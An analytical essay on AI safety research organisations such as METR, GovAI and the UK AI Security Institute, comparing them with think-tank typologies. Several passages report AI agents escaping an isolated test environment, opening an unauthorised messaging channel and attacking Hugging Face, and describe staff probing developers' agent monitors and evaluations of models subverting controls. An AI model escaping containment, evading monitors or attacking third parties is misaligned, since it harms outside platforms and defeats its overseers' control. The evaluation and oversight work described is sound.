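# How AI safety research organisations advise governments and AI developers

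## The organisations and the work they do for governments and developers

AI safety research organisations are private or public bodies that mainly research the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. They test AI systems, investigate incidents, write policy analysis and supply experts, mostly for governments and the companies that build the systems. The field is young and small. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman, chief executive of the nonprofit Fathom, says a few dozen organisations worldwide evaluate AI.

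The companies discussed here are the frontier developers, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a handful of others. Their recent models can work as agents, carrying out long tasks on a computer, such as writing and running software, with little human supervision.

An evaluation is an empirical test of what an AI system can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. The simplest evaluations resemble exams. Scale AI, a company that builds tests and training data for AI, worked with the US government's testing centre on one called DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve harmless or harmful purposes. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale ran roughly 30 frontier models through it. The models typically got about half the questions right,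 and the best got about two thirds. The test covered safeguards as well as capability. Models usually answered a question even when they had classed it as potentially dangerous.

A low score on a test may mean that a model lacks the ability, or only that the testers didn't ask in the right way. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, pronounced "meter"), a nonprofit in Berkeley, tries to rule out the second explanation. When Time profiled it in early 2024, its staff wanted to know whether a model could earn money, buy computing power and spread copies of itself across the internet. They searched for the prompts that produced the best performance, gave the model tools and trained it further on the relevant skills. If it still came nowhere near succeeding, they were fairly confident that the released version would fail too.

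This argument is sensible, but it works only while models fail. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, expected her team to become less sure of its assessments as models improved, and she seems to have been right. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### Why governments and developers look outside

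Governments seek outside advice because they are short of people who understand AI. GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, is a policy research institute with staff in Britain and the United States. In GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), its director Ben Garfinkel writes that decision-makers lack a full picture of their policy options and often lack basic information about what current systems can do, and that expertise inside government bodies is scarce. Officials have conceded much the same, so the claim does not rest only on GovAI, which exists to relieve the shortage and might overstate it. Elham Tabassi, then chief technology officer of the US AI Safety Institute, told Time that her agency did not have all the answers on how to evaluate AI systematically.

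Governments are reluctant to rely on developers to assess their own products, because developers have an interest in selling them. Marta Granados Hernández, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), observes that governments do not want to depend on companies' own claims or on classified assessments from Washington.

Developers are in a different position because they own the systems and employ plenty of experts. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives the usual reasons for bringing in outsiders anyway: their assessments can check the company's safety claims, catch what its own staff overlooked and build trust. Outsiders may also know more about a specialised subject, such as biology, than the developer's own testers do.

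Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives one reason for using third-party evaluators, which are organisations outside a developer that assess its systems or practices. Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore shows the information to an evaluator, which examines it on the public's behalf and publishes reasoned conclusions. This arrangement is useful only to the extent that the public has good reason to trust the evaluator.

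Developers also face political pressure. In September 2026, executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary document that includes a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI cited the accord when it announced new outside assessments that November. California sued the company over its safety record the same week.

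### The main services

The best-known service is testing models before release. In June 2026 METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI supplied the final model, a second version labelled "railfree", and access to the raw chain of thought, which is the text a model generates while working through a problem. It also supplied a set-up guide and written answers to a METR questionnaire. METR then began to measure the model's time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes about half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR warned that the result depended heavily on how it analysed the runs. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the post.

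Evaluators now assess whole companies as well as single models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR wanted to assess the risk that AI agents used inside these companies would act against their developers' intentions. A test before public release would miss this risk, because staff may use a model long before anyone outside the company hears of it.

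AI safety researchers sometimes investigate AI systems after they have caused harm. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment, found an unauthorised way to exchange messages and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, for several days. Hundreds of agents eventually took part. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* describes how METR investigated the agents' behaviour alongside Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI systems. At the end of September METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony on the incident, which METR had investigated with the developer's cooperation.

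Policy analysis can make test results more useful to ministers, who cannot do much with a model's score of 67% on a chemistry test. Luca Righetti of GovAI tried to do this in a December 2025 report by estimating the harm AI could cause. According to GovAI's summary, he considered a scenario in which AI raised the share of science graduates able to synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also helped them plan an attack. He estimates that the yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, which he equates with 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion.

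Those figures imply roughly 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumed size of the epidemic. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) reviewed the report and arrived at similar medians, though all were very uncertain. The minister gets a conditional estimate with its assumptions stated, which is more useful than a test score but falls well short of a prediction.

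Drafting standards is slower work, and much of it goes into defining terms. On 16 October 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains the document's central term, "control incident". The AI system is the source of such an incident, because an agent has taken significant actions that nobody instructed, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident a computer system is the target. If an outsider tricks the agent with planted text, its actions count as instructed and the case is classified differently.

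Outside organisations also commented on this document as members of a task group in a NIST consortium, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. METR lists itself as a member of the consortium, which it calls by an earlier name, but it may not have been in the task group.

The organisations also supply people. In 2025 GovAI put 74 fellows through a three-month full-time programme, and alumni of its programmes went on to Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute. Other organisations lend staff temporarily. METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its publications, includes two cases from 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. Later, a METR employee and a Redwood employee did the same at OpenAI. They found new vulnerabilities at both companies.

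### The kinds of body

| Kind | Examples | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Private evaluators, mostly non-profit | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, Redwood Research | Testing models and safeguards, investigating incidents |
| Policy institutes | GovAI, RAND, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University | Policy analysis, training, briefing officials |
| State institutes | UK AI Security Institute, US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (renamed in 2026) | Testing models for governments, technical guidance |
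| Industry bodies | Frontier Model Forum | Shared practices among developers |
| Expert panels | The United Nations' scientific panel on AI | Summaries of the state of knowledge |

The table sorts organisations by their main work, but most of them also do other kinds. RAND is a large American research institute that covers nearly every field of policy, and the part relevant to this report also tests models. RAND (2024) announced Project Canary, a joint programme with METR in which RAND covered the risks of misuse and METR covered the risks of AI systems acting on their own. METR has also done policy work. It prototyped the idea that developers should commit in advance to stronger safeguards as measured capabilities rise, and many developers have since adopted such policies.

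Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models, does not fit the non-profit label well. CEPA calls it a start-up, and Apollo's website promotes a product called Watcher. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, so it can pool what developers know but is not a third party.

An AI safety institute is a state-backed technical body that tests and studies advanced AI. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) examined the British, American and Japanese institutes in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* and found that all three had technical staff and a mandate specific to the safety of advanced AI, but no regulatory powers.

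### From ARC Evals to embedded evaluators

Barnes left OpenAI in the summer of 2022, after three years there as a researcher. She thought a neutral third party should be developing evaluations. She also told Time that she had been one of the company's most openly critical employees and expected to be more effective from outside. She set up ARC Evals within the Alignment Research Center, a small AI safety nonprofit. In September 2023 ARC Evals announced that it would separate from its parent, and on 4 December 2023 it became METR.

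Several governments set up their own AI safety bodies in 2023 and 2024. The British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, the month it hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The United States announced its own institute that same month, and Japan followed in February 2024. By October 2024, Araujo and colleagues had counted seven jurisdictions with such a body, if one includes the European Union, whose AI Office also has regulatory powers. CEPA lists Germany, Brazil, Israel and China as later additions.

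The British and American government institutes have changed their names as the politics changed. In 2025 the British institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By October 2026 the American institute had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, after an executive order required federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

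Until the autumn of 2026, outside evaluators mostly had access only to a model and some documents. In an embedded evaluation, outside researchers work inside the developer, with access to internal systems, documents and staff. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic pledged to admit such evaluators, and on 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes what followed at OpenAI but judges that it falls short of Altman's promise.

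### Where the main bodies stand at the end of 2026

METR has the deepest access of any evaluator whose terms are public. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had admitted a METR team. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the team has six people, who have company hardware, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Three weeks later METR published its first large result, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how far AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Staffing is the main limit on METR's work, and Barnes has said that the organisation struggles to hire enough researchers.

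Four organisations signed agreements with OpenAI, which the company described on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will run two assessments, one on alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and one on monitoring. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside the company, looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

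Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has the shortest stay, six weeks starting in early December. It will review the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar faults. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, makes a similar complaint about the whole programme in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

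The British institute is in the strongest position of the state institutes. CEPA credits it with evaluating more than 30 frontier models and with pre-release access agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, the institute found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have helped users develop biological weapons. OpenAI fixed them all, though the institute cannot compel a company to do so. CEPA's account is admiring, and its author holds a fellowship that bears Google's name, but the GPT-5 case is specific enough to count as some evidence.

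The American centre still produces technical work, including DualChem and the October guidance, but its standing inside the government is less secure. Officials at CAISSI, nominally an independent division of the Commerce Department, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to unnamed sources in an Associated Press report carried by PBS News, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026).

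## What counts as a think tank, and the main kinds

The broadest definition of a think tank covers any institution that provides research, analysis and advice on public policy. GovAI, METR and the UK AI Security Institute all meet it because they produce research that governments use. McGann (2016) begins with this definition in *Think Tanks and Governance in the United States*, but points out that it also covers government agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration.

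Narrower definitions leave out too much. Many scholars use the political scientist Andrew Rich's definition, which requires a think tank to be independent, non-profit and free of ties to an interest group. Wellstead and Howlett (2021), in *Re-Thinking Think Tanks*, object that this excludes government and industry research bodies from the start, and that it's unclear what "independent" means. Nearly everyone calls RAND a think tank, though McGann describes it as almost totally dependent on government contracts. Independence from the state is also a rather American test. Think tanks in Germany and the Netherlands often have close ties to political parties, and in some countries the law requires a ministry to sponsor them.

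McGann's compromise is to define think tanks as permanent bodies that produce policy research and advice for officials and the public. They may belong to a party, a university or a government. He also defines them as independent, which is hard to reconcile with belonging to a government. Permanence is a more useful criterion because it rules out temporary commissions.

't Hart and Vromen (2008), in *A New Era for Think Tanks in Public Policy?*, think a single definition of a think tank is neither possible nor desirable. They use a loose one, "policy-oriented, knowledge-intensive idea producers and processors", which would include most AI safety research organisations but gives very little information about them. We learn more by asking what kind of think tank an organisation is.

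### Weaver's three models

In *The changing world of think tanks* (1989), Weaver distinguished three models: the university without students, the contract researcher and the advocacy tank. He argued that each has its own inherent tensions. McGann, who later worked on the scheme with Weaver, adds details of staff, funding and product.

The kind of think tank known as a "university without students" hires people with strong academic credentials and lets them choose much of what they study. Foundations, companies and individual donors pay for the work. The staff write books and journal articles and hope to change the direction of policy over the long term. The Brookings Institution in Washington is the standard example. Scholars at these think tanks like to be thorough and qualify their conclusions, but the officials who have to act on those conclusions prefer them brief and without the qualifications.

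A contract research organisation hires much the same people, but government agencies pay for its work and largely set the questions. Its reports go to the agency, and the public may never see them. The work is usually relevant because the agency has said what it wants to know, but the agency may also prefer a particular answer.

McGann gives an example from 1995, when the US Agency for International Development (USAID) sponsored an American and a South African think tank to assess its own programmes in South Africa. The researchers concluded that the programmes deferred too often to the ruling African National Congress and so stunted the growth of civil society. USAID refused to release the study with that conclusion in it.

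An advocacy tank starts from a political or philosophical commitment. It recruits more from government, political parties and interest groups than from universities, and its money often comes from donors with a stake in the outcome. It publishes short papers on current debates, which busy officials are more likely to read than a monograph. McGann even says that advocacy tanks do no original research and only repackage existing work. Holding a consistent position makes it harder for them to appear objective. For example, readers who do not share the Heritage Foundation's conservative values may ignore its work, however good the analysis is.

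### Later additions

Other scholars soon found organisations that Weaver's models did not cover. McGann and Donald Abelson added vanity think tanks, which former presidents and other prominent people set up to secure their legacies. Party think tanks, such as Germany's Konrad Adenauer Foundation, also became a separate category. Diane Stone coined the term "think-and-do tank" for organisations that combine research with advocacy, technical assistance and training.

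't Hart and Vromen describe another kind, the government think tank, which may be a research division inside a ministry or an institute that is funded entirely by public money but runs its own research. They tend to be richer than private think tanks, and their budgets are steadier. Among the Australian examples listed, the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, had an annual revenue of 29 million Australian dollars, compared with 800,000 for the Institute of Public Affairs, a free-market advocacy think tank.

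Because they depend on public money, government think tanks are reluctant to raise subjects that might embarrass the government of the day. Even where researchers report freely, ministers have some influence over their priorities and yearly work plans. The state-backed AI institutes are in this category. CAISSI's officials, for example, were reportedly asked to answer informally to a White House office, which is the kind of pressure a government think tank can face.

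McGann also sorts think tanks by affiliation into seven types. Four are university, party, government and for-profit think tanks. A quasi-governmental think tank relies on government grants and contracts but sits outside the state's formal structure. A quasi-independent one is independent of the government, but a single donor, interest group or contracting agency supplies most of its money and has significant influence over it. The seventh type is autonomous from all of these. McGann adds that an autonomous think tank need not be objective, and he classes Heritage as autonomous.

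McGann's 2016 scheme has a for-profit type that includes the McKinsey Global Institute, contrary to Wellstead and Howlett's complaint that his scheme excludes organisations with private-sector funding. Their broader and fairer complaint is that most typologies sort organisations by what they are and leave it unclear what they do with knowledge.

Fraussen and Halpin (2017) argue in *Think tanks and strategic policy-making* that a think tank can help governments with long-term strategy only if it has substantial research capacity, reasonable autonomy and a long time horizon. They use capacity and autonomy to define four types. A strategic think tank has plenty of both, a "sole trader" has little of either, an "amateur" think tank has autonomy without much capacity, and an advocacy think tank has capacity but little autonomy. The advocacy label would be odd for a laboratory that needs someone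 else's permission to run its technical tests.

### Two alternatives to the label

Wellstead and Howlett would replace the think tank with a much wider class, which they call knowledge-based policy influence organisations. It includes think tanks, government policy labs, behavioural or "nudge" units, consultants, interest groups and lobbyists. They sort the members by asking three things:

- whether the organisation creates knowledge, spreads it or mobilises it to affect a decision;
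- whether it supplies knowledge independently or responds to a demand from government;
- whether it is permanent or ad hoc.

The answers produce twelve categories. Brookings is a permanent body that creates knowledge on its own initiative, whereas a task force creates knowledge at a government's request and then disbands. This scheme has a clear advantage for studying AI evaluators, because an organisation can belong to the class without offering any policy advice. METR's measurements alone would put it in the same category as Brookings.

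The scheme is unfinished. It comes from a conference draft in which several boxes of a Canadian example contain little more than question marks, and Brookings appears under the creation of knowledge in one grid and under its use in another. Brookings is placed inconsistently partly because organisations often do several of these things at once. METR, for example, measures models, publicises the results and gives evidence to the US Senate, so it could occupy at least two boxes.

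The other alternative is to study the whole policy advisory system, meaning all the sources inside and outside the state from which a government takes advice, instead of classifying organisations one at a time. John Halligan introduced the concept in 1995 and arranged advisers by location and by how much control the government has over them. A senior official is inside and under close control. A trade union and a private firm on a government contract are both outside, but the government has little control over the union and considerable control over the firm. Models of this kind assume that governments can control insiders more easily, and that insiders therefore have more influence.

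Craft and Howlett (2012), in *Policy formulation, governance shifts and policy influence*, challenge this assumption and argue that influence depends more on the content of advice than on the adviser's location. Craft and Howlett (2013), in *The dual dynamics of policy advisory systems*, explain that governments now take more advice from outside and that partisan advice has become more common inside, so we can no longer infer what sort of advice someone gives from their location. They propose classifying advice instead by whether it concerns the substance of a policy or the process of making it, and whether it reacts to an immediate problem or anticipates a distant one. An adviser has influence when their kind of advice suits the issue.

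The career of Markus Anderljung, GovAI's director of policy and research, offers a small test of the two accounts. According to GovAI, he has worked on secondment in the UK Cabinet Office and has served as a vice-chair in drafting the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. On the location model, he should have had most influence at the Cabinet Office, where he worked inside the government. Craft and Howlett would ask what officials needed to know at the time. Their account better explains the European case, in which an outsider with the right technical knowledge helped to write the code. Still, a vice-chair has a formal position as well as knowledge, so location may partly explain his influence there too.

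METR is harder to place in Craft and Howlett's scheme, which associates think tanks and academics with long-term advice on substance and leaves short-term crisis advice to political staff, consultants, lobbyists and the media. METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face was both technical and urgent. Fraussen and Halpin note that the proposed match between organisations and types of advice still needs empirical testing. AI evaluators would be a good place to begin.

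't Hart and Vromen report Rich's finding that US policymakers do not regard the most widely quoted think tanks as particularly influential. Rich also found that think tanks had the most influence early on, when governments were still deciding which problems to take up.

### Five organisations compared

The table applies Weaver's criteria to five organisations that advise governments or developers on AI. GovAI and METR describe their staff and funding in some detail, so their rows are more certain than the others.

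| Organisation | Staff | Funders | Clients or users | Main product | Nearest type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | Policy researchers, visiting scholars, training staff | Foundations and individual donors | Governments, frontier developers | Papers, advice, trained people | University without students |
| RAND | Researchers with academic credentials | Government contracts, some donations | Mainly government agencies | Reports | Contract researcher |
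| METR | Mostly technical researchers | Donors, a small public contract | Developers, governments, the public | Measurements and risk assessments | None fits well |
| Center for AI Safety | Technical researchers, advocates | Donors | Researchers, officials, the public | Technical research, public campaigns | Part academic, part advocacy |
| Frontier Model Forum | Own staff, experts from member companies | Member companies | Member companies | Shared safety practices | Industry association |

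GovAI resembles a university without students in some respects. It had 40 full-time staff at the end of 2025 and spent $11.9 million that year. Its philanthropic funders include Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and academics hold most of the seats on its board. GovAI lists 28 publications, reports and working papers for the year, on subjects from the labelling of AI agents to the cost of data centres. One report, ordinary think tank work that Brookings could have published, compared the cost of a hypothetical 100-megawatt data centre in the United States and the United Arab Emirates. The totals were similar, which suggests that something other than lower costs attracts American companies to the Gulf.

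The label is clearly flawed because GovAI has students. It received 18,000 applications for its three-month fellowships in 2025. It also gives frontier developers feedback on their safety policies and lends staff to governments. "Think-and-do tank" describes this mix of work better, although the term is loose enough to fit almost any active organisation.

RAND is the original contract researcher, and McGann uses it as a model for others. By 2016, however, it had begun to raise funds more widely. James Thomson, its former president, explained that the aim was to involve more people in RAND's work, and McGann says that it no longer depends mainly on defence money. RAND's work on AI need not follow the institute's overall pattern.

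The Center for AI Safety is a nonprofit in San Francisco that does technical research. In 2023 it also organised a one-sentence public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Under McGann's strict definition, its research disqualifies it as an advocacy tank. Its campaigning also fits poorly with the category of "university without students", whose members keep their politics muted. Neither activity seems incidental, so it is best to call the organisation a hybrid.

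The Frontier Model Forum is easier to place, because it's an industry association. The developers that pay for it are also its clients. GovAI lists it under "industry" when reporting where GovAI's own former fellows work. Fraussen and Halpin would not count it as a think tank, since they treat research bodies that serve an interest as interest groups. Under McGann's looser scheme, it could still count as quasi-independent. A government that consults the Forum is consulting the developers that fund it, though the Forum's documents may still be technically sound.

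METR fits Weaver's models worst. Its website lists 27 technical staff, and its *Careers* page promises base salaries competitive with those of top AI labs. It therefore competes for staff with the companies it assesses, whereas the think tanks in Weaver's models recruit from universities or politics. Its funding is closer to that of Brookings. METR's named donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, the UK AI Security Institute and many individuals. A small part of its income comes from a contract to help the European AI Office assess the risk of losing control of AI systems.

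METR is hard to classify as a think tank mainly because of what it produces. McGann expects a think tank to turn research into advice on public policy. METR does some of that, but its stated mission is to discover and publish evidence about what AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how well the safeguards work, and it leaves most of the decisions to others.

### Is an evaluator a contract researcher?

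Most of METR's evaluations depend on access supplied by the company whose systems it is evaluating. This arrangement may amount to contract research, or it may not fit any category in the older typologies of think tanks.

There is a good case for calling METR's early 2026 assessment of four frontier developers contract research, because it resembled a commercial engagement in many ways. Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR, mentions negotiating agreements as part of its work. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies had a say over how non-public evidence was used. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, a system similar to those used in confidential work for government agencies. For the most sensitive work on unreleased models, only the researchers directly involved have the information, and they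 discuss it under codenames.

Weaver's contract researchers have faced the same problem for decades: the organisation they evaluate also controls access. USAID, for example, commissioned a study of its own programmes and then controlled the release of the results. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair compensation and that the field should model itself on larger, established industries. If a developer requests a test and pays for it, the evaluator is doing contract research.

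The first argument for a new category concerns funding. METR's *Featured Research* page states that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies give it access to their models and free use of them. In ordinary contract research, a single agency typically pays for the study, sets the question and receives the answer. By contrast, donors pay for METR's work, developers provide access, and METR writes for the public and governments as well as for the companies.

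METR can also study questions that require no privileged access. Its *Why donate?* page cites a randomised trial in which experienced open-source programmers systematically overestimated how much AI tools helped them. A contractor that did only commissioned work might never have run this trial.

A contract researcher who loses a client can look for another, and donors can be replaced too, at least in principle, but only Anthropic can give METR access to Anthropic's internal models. An evaluator may therefore have plenty of money from many sources and still depend on one company for a particular piece of work. Typologies that measure dependence by funding don't capture this. McGann would probably class METR as autonomous, because no single donor controls it.

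These differences are real but do not amount to a new kind of organisation. The UK AI Security Institute is a government think tank, METR is funded by donations and Apollo sells a product, yet all three need developers to give them access. Because such different types of organisation share this need, access is better treated as a separate dimension, recorded alongside staff, funding and product. Adding access to the comparison shows that METR is funded like a university without students but works under some of the same conditions as a contract researcher.

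Weaver warned that mixing the academic and contractor models can be difficult, and METR faces the tensions of both. It must explain uncertain results to officials who would prefer a number, as academic think tanks do. It must also agree with the company it assesses on what evidence it can publish, as the redactions in its October assessment of Anthropic show.

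## Position between universities, the state, the media and business

METR recruits from the companies it assesses, relies on donations and gives evidence to politicians, so it has to satisfy several groups that want different things. *Hybrid intellectuals* (Medvetz, 2006) offers a theory of such organisations, based on a study of American think tanks and two concepts from the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu.

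A field is a social arena, such as academia or politics, with its own rewards and standards. Physicists gain standing by publishing work that other physicists respect, and politicians gain it by winning elections. Capital is any resource that helps people compete in a field. On Think Tanks (2015), a website about think tanks, gives money, knowledge, prestige and contacts as examples. The same resource can be worth a lot in one field and little in another. A doctorate, for example, helps more in a university than in an election campaign.

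### Medvetz's argument

Medvetz gives up on defining think tanks and asks instead how they became distinct from universities, lobby groups and media outlets, and what they still need from each. Carrigan (2013), in *Book Review*, explains the reason given in Medvetz's later book, *Think Tanks in America*, which is that no property is common to all the organisations called think tanks, so sorting them into types tends to go on for ever.

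Think tanks need four resources that they cannot produce enough of by themselves. Universities supply the academic credentials that make a think tank's work believable, politicians provide the access that makes it useful, journalists make it known, and donors provide most of the money.

Academic credibility, political access, publicity and funding each limit how far a think tank can pursue the others, because the people who supply them have their own standards. A thorough study may appear after the vote it was meant to inform. Academics may trust a think tank less if it takes a company's money. Political access attracts journalists, and publicity helps with fundraising, but scholarly rigour usually requires some distance from politicians, journalists and funders.

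On Think Tanks concludes that, under this theory, the best strategy is usually to stay somewhere in the middle. Brookings paid more attention to the media when louder competitors appeared, and newer right-wing think tanks hired people with doctorates and started scholarly journals. Mixing resources in this way can itself be a source of power. In *Murky Power*, Medvetz (2012) argues that organisations can claim a role as mediators by combining resources that don't normally go together.

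He thinks this power has a serious drawback. In a passage from his book, reprinted in On Think Tanks' *Book Review* (2014), he claims that the need for recognition, funding and media attention powerfully limits a think tank's capacity to question the premises of a policy debate. He allowed for exceptions in an interview with Bruckner (2015), in *The Think Tank Scholar*. The New America Foundation was willing to stay small, which made it less dependent on funders, and its staff of current and former journalists knew how to get attention cheaply. For a while it could ask unusual questions, such as whether Americans should think about poverty differently.

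### The evidence and the main objection

Medvetz compiled a database of 1,011 experts at 22 major American think tanks, read archives and interviewed 45 people, including congressional staff and reporters who used the experts' work. Of the experts whose highest degree he could establish, 51% had a doctorate. He compares this with university teachers in the social sciences, 93.5% of whom had a doctorate or a first professional degree, such as one in law. Only the university figure includes professional degrees, and adding them to the think tank figure raises it to about 62%.

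About 57% of the experts had worked in at least two of the four fields, and only 13% had a purely academic background. Purely academic careers were not the most common kind at any of the think tanks, including Brookings. In 2003, 20 of 25 prominent think tanks relied mainly on donations, and only two generated most of their own income.

These figures are good evidence that think tanks draw on several fields and depend on outsiders, but much weaker evidence that a think tank must give up some of one resource to gain another. Medvetz found no clear relation between an organisation's share of doctorates and its success. The Heritage Foundation, which many people judged the dominant think tank in Washington, was in the bottom third for doctorates. Heritage may have given up scholarship for political access, or doctorates may not matter much in Washington.

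Medvetz concedes in *Think Tanks as an Emergent Field* that the concept of a think tank is "fuzzy, mutable, and contentious". He builds this vagueness into his theory, in which an organisation becomes a think tank when the relevant people recognise it as one. The main objection is that this makes it difficult to find a case that would count against the theory.

According to Columbia Journalism Review's *received wisdom*, Brookings scholars were once sceptical of the media but later became better represented on the television programme NewsHour than those of any other policy group. If media visibility reduces academic standing, Brookings should have lost some, yet it was still near the top of Medvetz's list for doctorates. A defender of the theory can answer that Brookings is unusually skilled at balancing, but then the theory is confirmed both by think tanks that combine the resources and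 by those that fail to.

Researchers could test the theory by following organisations over time. If it is right, scholarly work should tend to fall after donor income or press coverage rises. Medvetz's figures cover a single point in time, so they cannot show whether this happens. They also cover only prominent think tanks, which leaves out those that tried to balance four resources and closed.

### Three AI organisations

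Testing the scheme on AI safety research organisations requires an observable measure of each resource. Peer-reviewed papers can stand for academic credentials, government posts for political access, press citations for visibility and income for money. Nobody appears to have published comparable counts for these organisations, so the table uses looser evidence. It leaves out the press, where the evidence is thinnest, and adds access to AI models.

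| Resource | METR (evaluator) | GovAI (policy institute) | UK AI Security Institute (state institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic standing | Reports on its own website, a randomised trial | 28 publications, reports and working papers in 2025, academics on the board | Technical staff, tests of more than 30 models |
| Political access | Senate testimony, a contract with the European AI Office | Secondment to the Cabinet Office, former fellows in government | Belongs to the British government |
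| Money | Donors, a small public contract | Foundations and individuals, $11.9 million spent in 2025 | Public funds |
| Model access | Internal models at four developers | None needed for most of its work | Pre-release agreements with four developers |

GovAI fits the scheme best because it combines research with close contacts in government, much like Brookings, whose experts had most often worked in both academia and government. However, GovAI's academic standing is lower than its number of publications suggests, because that number includes working papers and reports, which need not pass peer review.

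The British institute hardly needs to balance competing demands, because it has political access as part of the government and does not have to please donors. METR lists the institute among its donors, so the institute also funds another AI safety organisation. Medvetz's theory would predict that politics influences such a body more than the other fields do, and the institute's change of name from "Safety" to "Security" is consistent with this.

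Press citations are the weakest of the four indicators. Time and Business Standard have profiled METR, which shows that journalists find it interesting. Bruce Stokes of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom Medvetz interviewed, said that think tanks count press mentions because they can be counted, even if they're arguably not worth very much.

METR's standing is difficult to explain with the four original resources. It has some of each, but other organisations have more academic credentials, closer political contacts or a public budget. METR stands out because developers let it examine their models.

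### Is model access a form of capital?

Bourdieu's concept of capital is broad enough to include model access, because an evaluator can use that access to obtain other resources. Access after the attack on Hugging Face allowed METR to investigate, and the investigation gave it findings to report to the Senate. Access also has a drawback, as Medvetz would expect, because other researchers cannot check the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's October assessment.

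Medvetz places a think tank close to business when companies fund it or its experts have worked for them. Like the older typologies, these measures would leave out METR's dependence on developers for access to models. His scheme therefore covers model access only if we count it as a fifth resource.

Political access is the one of the original four most like access to an AI developer, since ministers can also stop taking an organisation's calls. But a think tank that falls out with one party can wait for the next election, whereas a safety organisation that falls out with Anthropic can't rely on a regular vote to change the company's leadership.

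The value of access to the most advanced models depends on the research. David Krueger, a professor of AI at the University of Montreal, told Transformer for its article *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that many researchers think they must work in industry to study these models. Some feel that their work is less relevant without access. Yet Transformer also reports that access varies within the companies, and some employees say they have little more than academics do. Part of the value of access may be prestige.

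### When the state dominates

Medvetz based his theory on the United States, where universities, companies and the media are fairly independent of the government. The theory is harder to apply to China. *Navigating the In‐Between Space* (Zhang, 2025) studies two Chinese think tanks that work on AI governance. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) works under the industry ministry, and the Centre for International Security and Strategy (CISS) is part of Tsinghua University.

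Zhang uses the concept of "communities of practice", groups of people who develop shared ways of working by doing something together, rather than Bourdieu's concept of a field. This approach pays more attention to cooperation than Bourdieu's, because a field is above all a place where people compete. Zhang finds that both think tanks act as brokers between communities, connecting government, companies and academics within China and, in some cases, linking them with groups abroad. The two influence AI governance in subtly different ways, which Zhang attributes to their types of organisation and their relationships with the government.

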